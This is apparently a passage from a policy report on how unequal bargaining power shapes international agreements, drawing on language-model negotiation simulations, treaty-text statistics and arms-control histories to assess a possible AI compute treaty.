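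In this game, the researchers compare the final deal with each party's secret minimum instead of holding a vote. In a later version, from *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the parties vote after every proposal, and the first proposal with enough support becomes the deal.

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, varied the voting rule. GPT-4.1 played three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group, in 12 games where their interests conflicted. Each game had two versions, which gave 24 final votes under each rule. Under majority rule the representatives passed 15 deals, all of which left at least one group worse off than no deal would have. Under unanimity they passed only two, and both benefited every group. Students without a veto had behaved rather similarly in Nottingham, where two of the three players took everything in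 65 percent of games.

Each of Ali's conflict games contained a compromise that would have benefited all three groups, but under unanimity the proposer offered it in only two of the 24 cases. Ali then ran 60 simpler games under unanimity with Qwen3-Next-80B. In one of them, the three groups would get 41, 42 and 42 points if they failed to agree. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The first, the only one that could make an offer, proposed one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted it down, so all three groups got their no-deal points.

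Although a veto protected the weaker party from a bad deal, it couldn't ensure that party got a good one. In all 60 games, the representative at risk of a loss had asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer offered one only six times. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered one 31 times, about as often as if it had picked plans at random.

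Someone who saw only the voting record from these games would blame the party that vetoed the offer. The same problem arises in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, where campaigners can see which government objected but may not know who rejected a compromise before it became a formal proposal.

In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) simulated an alliance under pressure from its strongest member. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American attempts to acquire Greenland. Adl and Williams argue that alliances are often better at deterring outsiders than at restraining their leader, because each member hopes another will take on the burden of confronting the leader. Parties to a compute treaty would also be tempted to leave the confrontation to others if they caught the United States breaking the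 treaty.

The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9 percent of the games, all of them from three of the eight models. The most successful, DeepSeek V3.2, used a five-round strategy that worked entirely through Denmark and bypassed Greenland. All eight models became more aggressive when the prompt emphasised possible American coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation almost back to its normal level.

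Legal norms might restrain a strong state in this way, but a model prompted with text about international law may simply produce moves that sound more lawful. Governments also choose how to frame a dispute, and the strongest is unlikely to choose a framing that restrains it. The models' training data probably included a good deal of commentary on Greenland, so a simulated Denmark that resists may be repeating journalists' predictions about the real one.

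### Whether models favour the strongest party

A model might also favour whichever party is dominant. *Digital Pantheon*, by Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, describes PoliCon, a benchmark based on 2,225 records from the European Parliament. When models drafted compromises on this benchmark, they systematically favoured the dominant party's positions. If a simulated treaty ended up close to American preferences, this bias could be the reason, regardless of how much bargaining power the United States had in the game.

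Van Mulders and colleagues tried to make their models more partisan by training them on Flemish parties' manifestos for the 2019 election. In their simulated coalition talks, a mediator drafted the agreement using the model trained for the largest party and a list of every party's Banzhaf power. The largest party, N-VA, had the most influence in all three simulations, as would be expected when its model drafts the agreement. In early tests, an untrained mediator had the same list, but moderate parties did better. The mediator's bias can therefore favour different parties, so researchers can't remove it by discounting the strongest party's result.

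Instructions and scoring also affect the results. Kang and Yairi studied how models cope with different group sizes and procedures in a similar scored game, and found that carefully designed protocols and prompts greatly improved their success. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) counts a negotiation as unresolved if the parties keep labelling their proposals as counter-offers, even when the proposals have become the same in substance. This is defensible, since diplomats can also agree on everything and still not sign, but it means that the number of failures depends partly on how a model uses a label.

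Comparisons like Ali's between majority rule and unanimity are more reliable than a single simulated outcome, because the same model plays under both rules and a constant bias would affect both. They would still mislead if the bias changed with the rule, for instance if a model deferred more to the strongest party once that party had a veto. Running the same games with several models, and with people, would help show whether this happens.

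## Statistical studies of treaty texts

States negotiate each treaty only once, so researchers can't repeat a negotiation under several voting rules as they can a game. Statistical studies instead compare many treaties. The United Nations had put more than 50,000 international agreements online by 2009.

Some researchers answer a fixed list of questions about each treaty, such as whether it allows inspections or gives some parties more votes than others. They can then check whether unequal rights are more common in treaties among unequal states. Others search a new treaty for passages copied from older ones, which may show whose lawyers supplied the wording. Researchers can also place each government's opening position and the final outcome on the same scale to measure which government came closest to what it wanted.

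All of these methods infer influence from its results. *Determining the Authorship of Preferential Trade Agreements* (Lugg, Lund and colleagues, 2019) points out that governments often claim to have played the dominant role in writing a trade agreement. Outsiders can't easily check these claims because governments negotiate in private.

### Unequal power and unequal rights

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) describes an unusually thorough example of the first method. Koremenos drew agreements at random from the UN collection in four fields: economics, the environment, human rights and security. She left out agreements between a single state and an international organisation, and any too vague for an observer to tell whether the parties were keeping them.

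Trained coders answered more than 500 questions about each text. They recorded how many states had to ratify it, whether any particular state had to be among them, who monitored compliance, how any new body voted, and how a party could leave. Two people coded each agreement independently and disagreed on about 4 percent of the questions. A different team judged what problem the parties were trying to solve, so that the coders' answers about design wouldn't influence that judgement.

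The finished sample contains 234 agreements, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's 2016 book on the project. Just over half provide for monitoring, though this may only require members to report on themselves. Among disarmament agreements, 63 percent give an international organisation a formal role in monitoring, compared with less than a quarter of other security agreements. An AI inspectorate would therefore have many precedents.

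Koremenos expected powerful states to ask for greater control over an agreement. *Asymmetric design rules, voting, and power* (2016), the chapter that tests this, concludes that treaty design only partly reflects power. Parties of unequal power often agree to unequal monitoring or punishment, but seldom to weighted voting. An assessment of a compute treaty should therefore consider whose data centres inspectors may enter as well as who has a vote.

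In an early version of the sample, the parties had equal rights and duties in 79 percent of the 142 agreements. Of the 25 security agreements, 17 were equal, seven gave some parties greater procedural rights, and one was unequal in its basic aims. With so few security agreements, each one counts for four percentage points.

The coders also worked only from the texts, so they would have missed the informal control that Stone describes. The figure of 79 percent is probably too high as a measure of how equally states are treated in practice.

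The sample also includes only agreements that states concluded and registered. It therefore omits failed talks, such as those in which a dominant state demanded an exemption and the others walked away. Omitting these talks could hide either a strong state's power to prevent limits or weaker states' power to refuse unfair ones, so it is unclear which way the omission distorts the results.

### Leaving and being outvoted

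Koremenos (2016) reports in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses* that, of the 234 agreements in the sample, 70 percent have a withdrawal clause, which lets parties leave, and 19 percent have an escape clause, which lets them suspend some obligations in exceptional circumstances. Only 13 have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

*Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) examined how states design withdrawal clauses, including how much notice a departing party must give, and links these choices to the problem the parties face, such as the temptation to cheat. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) explains why a withdrawal clause might attract members. A state can join knowing it may leave if others do or if circumstances change, and a long notice period protects it from a partner's sudden departure.

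The Paris climate agreement is a good test of whether notice periods constrain a powerful state. It barred withdrawal for its first three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost an election. His successor rejoined, and the country was outside the agreement for 107 days. When Trump withdrew again in January 2025, the three-year bar had expired and the exit took one year. With the four months' notice that Finke proposes for an AI agreement, the first withdrawal could have taken effect in October 2017.

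Exit clauses are also more common under some voting rules than others. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans report that, among the founding treaties of international organisations, exit clauses appear in 41 percent of those that require unanimous decisions, 57 percent of those that give each state one vote and decide by majority, and 77 percent of those that weight votes.

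Daßler and colleagues explain the pattern as insurance for weak states, which fear that stronger members will outvote them after they join and so ask for either a veto or a right to leave. They found both safeguards more often where the founders were more unequal in power. When governments were designing the International Monetary Fund in 1944, an adviser to the US State Department wrote that the small countries' right to withdraw would discourage the large ones from using their votes without restraint. The pattern might also arise because weighted votes are common in banks and funds, whose members pay in capital and need a procedure for getting it back.

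MIRI's two-power draft looks unusual compared with these treaties because it would give most of its parties neither a veto nor an easy way to withdraw. If the insurance theory is right, few of them would join without the threat of embargoes and sanctions.

A right to leave also helps strong states. Daßler and colleagues argue that major powers whose influence is declining increasingly use vetoes and exit threats to extract concessions, and they suggest special exit penalties for powerful members.

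### Who wrote the Trans-Pacific Partnership

The Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP) was a trade agreement that twelve countries finished negotiating in October 2015. It grew out of a 2005 agreement between Brunei, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore. The United States entered talks with these four in 2008, and seven more countries had joined by 2013. President Obama promoted the TPP as a way for America, rather than China, to write the rules of trade.

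Allee and Lugg (2016), in *Who wrote the rules for the Trans-Pacific Partnership?*, compared the TPP's text with the 74 trade agreements its members had signed since 1995. Their program searched for identical runs of about six words or more, long enough to exclude most everyday phrases. It then calculated what share of each older agreement's words reappeared in the TPP.

On average, 45 percent of the text of earlier US trade agreements reappeared word for word in the Trans-Pacific Partnership. The next highest figure was 33 percent, for the agreements of Australia, Peru and Canada, followed by 25 percent for Japan and 24 percent for Mexico. The ten earlier agreements that matched the partnership most closely were all American. In a comparison of 15 chapters, US agreements were the closest match in 11 and the second closest in the other four.

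Each percentage measures how much of an earlier agreement reappears in the TPP, so the American score of 45 percent does not mean that the United States wrote 45 percent of the TPP. If half of a 10,000-word agreement reappears in a 100,000-word text, the agreement scores 50 percent but accounts for only 5 percent of the new text. The scores are useful for comparing countries, and the United States has a clear lead. That lead remained when Allee and Lugg used only recent agreements and when they allowed small differences in wording.

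Allee and Lugg suggest that Japan and Mexico may have scored low because they joined late, though Canada joined in the same year as Mexico and scored much higher. New Zealand scored only 26 percent, so being a founder evidently gave it little influence over the final text once the United States had joined.

This method assumes that a government's earlier treaties show what it wants. Australia, for example, might get credit for phrases it had accepted from the United States in an earlier deal. When Allee and Lugg recalculated the scores of four such countries without their agreements with the United States, the scores fell only slightly. A harder problem is that governments may use another country's wording because they agree with it or because it saves time.

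Text matching would be less useful for a compute treaty. If the parties adopted an American draft and changed only its compute ceiling, from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP, a program would report an almost perfect match even though the United States had lost on the most important point.

### What changed when the United States left

President Trump withdrew the United States from the TPP in January 2017, days after taking office. He had campaigned against the agreement, and its text was already finished, so the withdrawal was not a response to other parties changing the terms. This makes it a fairly good test of what a dominant state's presence had added.

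The first obstacle for the remaining eleven countries was the TPP's entry-into-force condition. Unless all twelve ratified, the TPP needed ratification by states with at least 85 percent of the group's combined economic output, and the United States alone had about 60 percent. The eleven therefore wrote a short new treaty that needed only six ratifications to enter into force, which it did in December 2018. It incorporates nearly all of the TPP's thirty chapters by reference but suspends 22 provisions.

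Eleven of the 22 concern intellectual property. They include longer patents to make up for official delays, protection for the test data behind new medicines, copyright lasting 70 years after an author's death, and rules on digital locks and the liability of internet companies. The United States had pushed for most of these on behalf of its drug and entertainment industries. It had wanted twelve years of protection for biologics (medicines made from living cells) and had already settled for eight years, or five combined with other measures.

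One suspension covered a provision in the investment chapter that let companies bring claims over contracts with governments. Other suspensions dealt with express deliveries, government procurement and the pricing of medicines, and two only adjusted the timing of exceptions for Malaysia and Brunei. The table compares the suspensions with the text-matching results for five chapters.

| Chapter | Average share of earlier American chapters found in the TPP | Provisions suspended |
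|---|---|---|
| Investment | 80% | 1 |
| Financial services | 68% | 1 |
| Services in general | 62% | 1 |
| Telecommunications | 58% | 1 |
| Intellectual property | 45% | 11 |

The chapters with the most American wording remained almost intact, while a chapter with less of it lost the most. Copied text is therefore a poor guide to what the other parties had accepted unwillingly. They may have liked the American investment rules, or at least not minded them, but they had opposed much of the intellectual-property chapter throughout the talks.

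Wallach (2022), a critic of such agreements, told a US congressional commission that the eleven had only "ever-so-slightly modified" the TPP. That is a fair description of the text, but small changes don't imply that American influence was small. Each country had already traded concessions with the others, and reopening one chapter might have led to demands to reopen the rest. The eleven also suspended provisions instead of deleting them, partly in the hope that the United States would return. The suspensions are therefore closer to a minimum estimate of American influence, because they cover only what the others disliked enough to suspend, not everything they would have written differently if the United States had never taken part.

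The eleven could also go on without the United States, because countries such as Japan and Canada still gain from lower tariffs between them. A compute limit would achieve much less without the United States, so its parties would have much more reason to offer the United States concessions before it left.

### Depth and the number of parties

The formal models predict that agreements with many parties will be shallow. Thomas Bernauer and colleagues tested this prediction in *Is There a "Depth versus Participation" Dilemma in International Cooperation?* (2013), using data on more than 200 global environmental treaties. They considered depth too broad to measure with one number, so they examined several treaty features separately.

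Treaties with more specific obligations had fewer parties, which is consistent with the models. Monitoring and enforcement provisions had no such effect. Treaties that offered assistance to their members had considerably more parties, and those with procedures for settling disputes also tended to have more.

A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a very specific obligation, so these results suggest that it would deter some governments from joining. Offers such as MIRI's, of shared computing clusters and help with the cost of monitoring, might persuade some of them to join. The finding on monitoring is harder to apply to AI, because environmental monitoring often means that a government reports its own emissions, which reveals far less than an inspection of a leading developer's data centre.

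States also choose a treaty's design and its membership together. Drafters who expect 150 countries to take part may write vaguer obligations from the start, and they may offer assistance because they expect poor countries to join. In either case, the expected membership would have shaped the design, but the statistics would look much the same as if the design had attracted the members.

An agreement's time limit may also affect whether states reach agreement at all. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) compares agreements from a random sample and finds that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. This fits the idea that governments bargain harder over terms that will bind them for longer. If speed matters, the finding favours Finke's five-year term over MIRI's unlimited one, though states may also prefer permanent agreements for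 subjects that are difficult to negotiate anyway.

### Whether large states get more

Research on the European Union compares outcomes with what governments asked for. For each disputed point in a proposed law, specialists place each government's position and the final law on a scale from 0 to 100. Robert Thomson's *Resolving Controversy in the European Union* (2011) used this method and found few clear winners or losers among the member states.

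The distance between a government's preferred position and the outcome is an imperfect measure of its influence. If three governments want 20, 50 and 90 on a policy scale and the law ends up at 50, the middle government gets everything it asked for, perhaps without persuading anyone. A large state that wanted 90 and moved a law from 20 to 60 would appear less successful.

Large states seem to do better when the dispute is over who gets what. In *Weak States and Institutionalized Bargaining Power in International Organizations*, Schneider (2011) writes that the results of routine bargaining of this kind depend more on political and economic leverage than on the formal rules, and that weak states do badly. But when the European Union considers admitting new members, a state that expects to lose can threaten to block their admission, and Schneider argues that this lets even weak states get more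 from their membership.

No country dominates the EU as much as the United States dominates AI. Even Germany produces only about a quarter of the Union's economic output. EU members also bargain over so many subjects that a country that loses on one can expect compensation later, which a treaty limited to compute could hardly offer.

Still, the enlargement result suggests that weaker states gain from new members mainly if admission requires their consent. If a compute treaty required every party to approve a newcomer, the Netherlands could ask for a say over inspections in return for its approval.

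## Case histories from arms control and satellite communications

Statistics can't show whether the Dutch government would dare to use such a right against Washington, but diplomatic archives record what governments did with comparable rights when they negotiated over nuclear weapons, poison gas and satellites. For some of these talks, historians can read what officials told one another in private.

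### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and a United Nations commission of twelve states was tasked with bringing the technology under international control. The commission decided by majority, but its reports went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soviet diplomats had insisted on this arrangement in December 1945. As the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out, most members of the General Assembly were politically closer to the United States, so having the commission report to the Assembly would have suited Washington better.

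Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces the June 1946 speech in which Bernard Baruch, the chief American negotiator, presented his government's plan. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and license the rest. A country that broke the rules would face immediate punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock, but only once an adequate system of control was operating. Baruch added enforcement to the plan, which an earlier American report had left out to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union.

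The United States was the strongest state and held a veto itself, but it wanted to abolish the veto. It could usually count on a majority, so it needed the veto less than the Soviet Union did. Soviet delegates argued, in a record held by the National Library of New Zealand, that the proposed agency would be a trust dominated by the United States through its reliable voting majority. China might say the same of a fifteen-seat compute council if American allies won most of the elected seats.

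The Soviet Union proposed to ban atomic weapons first and discuss controls afterwards, while keeping the veto. Its position shifted slightly over the next six months, although the Department of Energy's history finds that neither side showed the least inclination to change. Soviet cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a call for permanent international inspection bodies in November, after the Americans attacked the Soviet proposals for omitting them. By December the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, also accepted that inspectors could make day-to-day decisions by majority, as Kihss (1946) reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. He still refused to give up the veto over punishment.

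Time's *The Inflexibles* reports that Britain, Canada and the Netherlands also signaled that they were unhappy with the American approach, and that only Australia and Brazil supported Baruch's demand for an immediate showdown. Baruch then accepted a Canadian amendment that sent his text to a committee for rewording. The political recommendations came back only slightly modified and still banned vetoes. The commission adopted the report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The nine governments that voted with the United States had changed some of the plan's wording, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from taking effect.

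Even if a different voting rule had avoided the veto dispute, the talks would probably have failed at another point. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko wrote decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. Another Soviet diplomat told an aide to Baruch that his government wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The American government would not surrender its bombs without controls while Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, find that radical schemes of this kind can win broad support, but that the support may be "tenuous and cynical".

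### The partial test ban of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. The main difficulty was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Scientists from both sides concluded that year that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. But some tremors would remain unidentified, and the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban* estimated that these might lead to as many as 100 demands for inspections a year. American officials wanted to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which they took to mean about 20 inspections a year.

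The two sides then bargained over the number. The figures below come mainly from Time's *Test Ban Chronology* and the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

| Date | Inspections the United States wanted each year | Inspections the Soviet Union would accept |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 20 | None |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 4 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

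In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, thought he was accepting an American offer on the number of inspections. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed the number informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The Soviet side came away believing that Dean had offered two to four, while Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten.

According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), President Kennedy was willing by 1963 to consider six inspections or even five. That left a gap of only two or three visits, but his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, warned in a memorandum of 12 February that the government had no clear position on many other questions about how the treaty would work. Khrushchev also had the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered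 how weak his country was.

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The negotiations took twelve days. The United States dropped a clause that would have permitted peaceful explosions in these environments, and in exchange the Soviet Union accepted a right of withdrawal.

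The result suited both armed forces fairly well. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to test everywhere, but they kept the right to test underground, and by August 1963 the Pentagon was preparing higher-yield underground tests. Burr and Montford consider the treaty an important success for public health because it ended American and Soviet fallout, but add that it made underground testing routine and so helped the arms race continue. Other countries got protection from most of the fallout, but not the complete ban that India had proposed at the United Nations in 1961. The Kennedy administration had responded to India's proposal by saying that the countries able to test should make the treaty.

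Britain took part in the talks and wanted fewer inspections than the United States did. In 1962 Kennedy was inclined to accept a British compromise, partly because he expected the Soviet Union to reject it and take the blame. The strongest state can therefore support a weaker party's proposal without their positions moving any closer.

More than a hundred states later joined the treaty, but its amendment rule gave them little control. A third of the parties can call a conference, but an amendment needs a majority that includes all three original parties, according to the treaty text in NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty*. In January 1991 the other members used a conference in New York to call for a complete test ban. Britain and the United States voted against continuing the work, and the majority could only ask the conference's president to keep consulting. A British minister explained, in Hansard's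 *Partial Test Ban Treaty*, that the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva was a better forum. The Geneva conference decides by consensus, so Britain could block a ban there too.

The original parties also controlled how strictly anyone applied the treaty. It forbids underground explosions that spread radioactive debris across a border, but both superpowers' tests sometimes did so. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) describe a "gentleman's agreement" that spared both public criticism. The United States and China could reach a similar understanding on a two-member compute council.

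### The complete ban of 1996

Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994, under the consensus rule. The United States at first wanted to allow very small explosions and to let parties leave easily after ten years. France and Britain wanted an exemption for tests of weapon safety. All three dropped these demands during 1995. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business*, a history of the talks, identifies that year as the breakthrough on banning explosions of any size.

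The nuclear powers accepted a ban on even very small tests partly because the members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty were deciding in 1995 whether to extend it, and the nuclear powers needed their votes. Scientific advisers had also told the American government that very small tests were of limited value. After more than a thousand tests, the United States could maintain its weapons with old data and computer simulations, which the test-ban treaty permits. India objected to this. A strong state gives up less by making a concession when it has another way of getting the same thing.

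China also obtained a higher voting threshold for inspections. The chairman's draft let a simple majority of the 51-member executive council, or 26 votes, send inspectors to a suspected test site. After talks between China and the United States, the threshold rose to 30 votes.

India wanted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to include a commitment to nuclear disarmament by a fixed date. When it didn't get one, it refused to sign, and in August 1996 it used the consensus rule to stop the Conference on Disarmament from adopting the text. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which doesn't require consensus, and the Assembly approved it in September by 158 votes to 3.

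Moving the treaty to New York allowed it to be adopted, but it cannot enter into force until 44 listed states, including India, ratify it. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on a list that included India, which saw this as an attempt to pressure it into joining. The requirement gave India a second way to block the treaty, and it lets any of the other 43 states block it too.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, which gives each of them a veto. The United States, the strongest of them, has used its veto. The Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed two thirds, as the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium* records. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, citing the American example. Nine of the 44 ratifications are now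 missing: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. In 2026 the treaty is still not in force. Amending the ratification requirement would be no easier, because a single negative vote defeats any amendment, according to an analysis on the website of the Federation of American Scientists.

Even so, no country except North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025, and the treaty's worldwide network of sensors already operates. The United States benefits from other countries' restraint without accepting a permanent obligation itself. It stopped testing in 1992, before the talks began, so the treaty may have had little to do with its restraint. For a compute limit, long lists of required ratifications look dangerous, but a finished text might influence behaviour even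 before it takes effect.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union jointly wrote the first full text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. As co-chairs of an eighteen-nation disarmament committee in Geneva, they presented separate but identical drafts in August 1967. The drafts allowed countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before that year to keep their weapons and required all others to promise never to acquire any. The other delegations spent the next ten months seeking concessions in return.

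| Subject | Drafts of August 1967 | Treaty of 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful use | A right to nuclear energy and to share in information | States that can help must also cooperate, and exchange covers equipment and materials |
| Disarmament | A hope in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith |
| Duration | Unlimited | 25 years, after which a majority of parties decides on extension |
| Review | One conference after five years | Further conferences every five years if a majority asks |
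| Inspections | Left blank | Compulsory for states without nuclear weapons only |

During negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Mexico proposed much of the language on disarmament and peaceful use, Italy objected to a permanent commitment, and Sweden pressed for regular reviews. These governments had influence because the treaty would have been worth little without them. Several of the states it was meant to restrain, including West Germany, Italy, Japan and Sweden, had the industry to build a bomb. Most countries would not have this leverage over a compute treaty.

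The duty to negotiate on disarmament has no deadline and no inspectors. The International Court of Justice advised unanimously in 1996 that states must both begin and conclude such negotiations. When the Marshall Islands sued Britain under this duty, the judges split eight to eight, and the court dismissed the case in 2016 on its president's casting vote, without deciding whether Britain had complied.

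The world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The reduction followed the end of the Cold War, and the main cuts came through treaties between Washington and Moscow in which no other country had a vote. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes that a two-country commission settled questions under these treaties by consensus. Non-nuclear states had no way to prevent Russia from suspending its part in the last of the treaties in 2023, or to keep that treaty from expiring in February 2026.

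The Non-Proliferation Treaty's limited duration gave non-nuclear states more influence, but only once. When the treaty's first 25 years ran out in 1995, the nuclear powers wanted a permanent extension. In return, they promised to finish a complete test ban by 1996, and the parties agreed to strengthen the treaty's reviews. China and France tested again within months, but negotiators completed the ban on time. By agreeing to the permanent extension, the non-nuclear states gave up their best means of pressure. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all failed to agree on a final document. Any of the five recognised nuclear powers can also veto an amendment to the treaty, so non-nuclear states can't change it against their wishes.

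In nuclear arms control, inspection and punishment fall almost entirely on states without nuclear weapons. After an opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, the International Atomic Energy Agency investigated and reported Iran to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits in a deal with six powers. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. The agency's reports showed that Iran kept to the limits at first, but Iran reduced its compliance as American pressure increased. The other five powers supported the deal but could not preserve its benefits for Iran.

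The additions of 1968 have therefore bound the nuclear powers mainly to attend conferences and defend their record. The exception is the clause on duration, which worked because the nuclear powers had to seek an extension of the treaty before a known date. Finke's five-year compute agreement would also set a known date, but a state that wanted to race would welcome its expiry. In 1995, by contrast, the strongest states feared the treaty's expiry.

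### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 parties and formally treats them more equally than the nuclear treaty does. No party may keep chemical weapons, and any party can demand a surprise inspection of any other. The United States proposed inspections that no state could refuse in 1984, when few people expected the Soviet Union to agree. After the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, the American government began to worry about its own military sites and chemical companies, and by 1991 it wanted the inspected country to have more control over what inspectors saw.

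The final text keeps the surprise inspection but lets the host cover sensitive equipment and negotiate access to particular rooms. Inspectors may have to wait up to 108 hours after they arrive before they enter the site. However, the voting rule favours inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or at least 31 members, vote within twelve hours to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. The United States could not block an inspection with a veto, as it could under MIRI's two-power draft, or with the votes of its closest allies alone.

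The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the United States made its exceptions in domestic law. Its implementing act of 1998 lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the country, although the convention provides for analysis abroad. Congress could weaken an agreement on testing AI models in the same way, for instance by barring foreign evaluators from taking their results out of the building. The refusal power remains untested because no party has requested a challenge inspection. Governments may fear retaliation or prefer not to reveal their intelligence.

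The United States also used its influence over staffing. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the organisation that runs the convention, and its members had re-elected him unanimously in 2000. In 2002 the American government accused him of mismanagement and called for his removal. Bustani argued that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the convention, because membership would have meant inspections there and weakened the case for war.

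In 2002 the United States, which paid over a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, tried to remove its director-general, José Bustani. The Executive Council didn't pass an American motion against him. The United States then had a special conference called, and in April the members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal required two thirds of the votes cast for or against, so the votes of about a third of the organisation's 145 members were enough. The following year, a tribunal of the International Labour Organization ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he had already been replaced.

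It is hard to say how much of this was due to pressure and how much to dissatisfaction with Bustani's management. The number of abstentions suggests that many governments didn't believe the charges enough to support them but didn't want to oppose the United States. A compute agency's director would be safer if removal required the votes of a majority of all members, not just of those voting.

### The waiver for India

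The Nuclear Suppliers Group consists of exporting countries that agree by consensus on conditions for selling nuclear equipment. It formed after India's first nuclear test in 1974, and from 1992 its members refused to supply countries that didn't open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors. India had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its military sites closed, so it could buy almost nothing from them.

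In 2005 the United States offered India civilian nuclear trade, which required an exemption from a Nuclear Suppliers Group rule. All 45 members had to consent, so any one of them could block the exemption. When the group met in August 2008, Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland objected. They wanted the exemption to end automatically if India tested another nuclear weapon, and to exclude technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing fuel.

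President Bush and his secretary of state telephoned the six governments, and the group met again two weeks later. On 5 September India's foreign minister publicly repeated that India would continue its voluntary halt to testing. The group approved the waiver the next day. The waiver refers to India's commitments and provides for consultation if circumstances change, but it contains neither of the conditions the six had wanted. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under inspection, but as part of its bargain with the United States.

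The objectors had formally equal power and a strong common position, but once the others dropped out, any state that still refused would have faced the diplomatic consequences alone. They also had commercial and political reasons to stay on good terms with India. In 2011 they regained part of what they had conceded, when the group made membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition for receiving enrichment and reprocessing technology.

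China has used the same rule more successfully. It has opposed India's membership of the group since 2016, and India is still not a member. Wasil and colleagues describe similar behaviour in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on exports of arms and dual-use technology, where critics have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists on its own. A consensus rule gives New Zealand and China the same right to block a decision, but China can withstand much more displeasure from other members.

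### Intelsat

Intelsat began in 1964 as, in effect, a jointly owned company that would provide satellite links for international telephone calls and television. The United States, which had the satellites and rockets, wanted a commercial organisation run by Comsat, an American company. European governments wanted more say than their share of the traffic would justify. Eleven countries were the first to sign the agreement.

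Members voted in proportion to their investment, and Comsat started with 61 percent. Newcomers could buy up to 17 percent in total, which would reduce existing shares proportionally and leave Comsat with at least 50.6 percent. Important decisions required a vote 12.5 points above the largest member's share, so Comsat needed support from other members, such as Britain with 8.4 percent and France with 6.1 percent. The other members could not pass anything without Comsat, which also managed the system.

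The members replaced these terms with a permanent agreement in 1971. No member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the new board, however much it invested. A decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two thirds of the votes between them, or all but three of the governors, whatever their votes. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could still stop a decision by the first route, because the others fell short of two thirds. But on a board of 25, for example, the second route let 22 governors pass a decision, so the United States needed three others to help block it. The agreement also provided for Comsat's management to end after a six-year contract.

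Few dominant states have given up so much formal control. The interim agreement provided for new negotiations, with a conference due by 1969, so other members didn't have to persuade the United States to reopen it. By then, membership had grown to around 70 states. More importantly, foreign governments owned the ground stations and telephone networks at the other end of international calls, and without them the American satellites would have carried little traffic. European countries were also planning satellites of their own.

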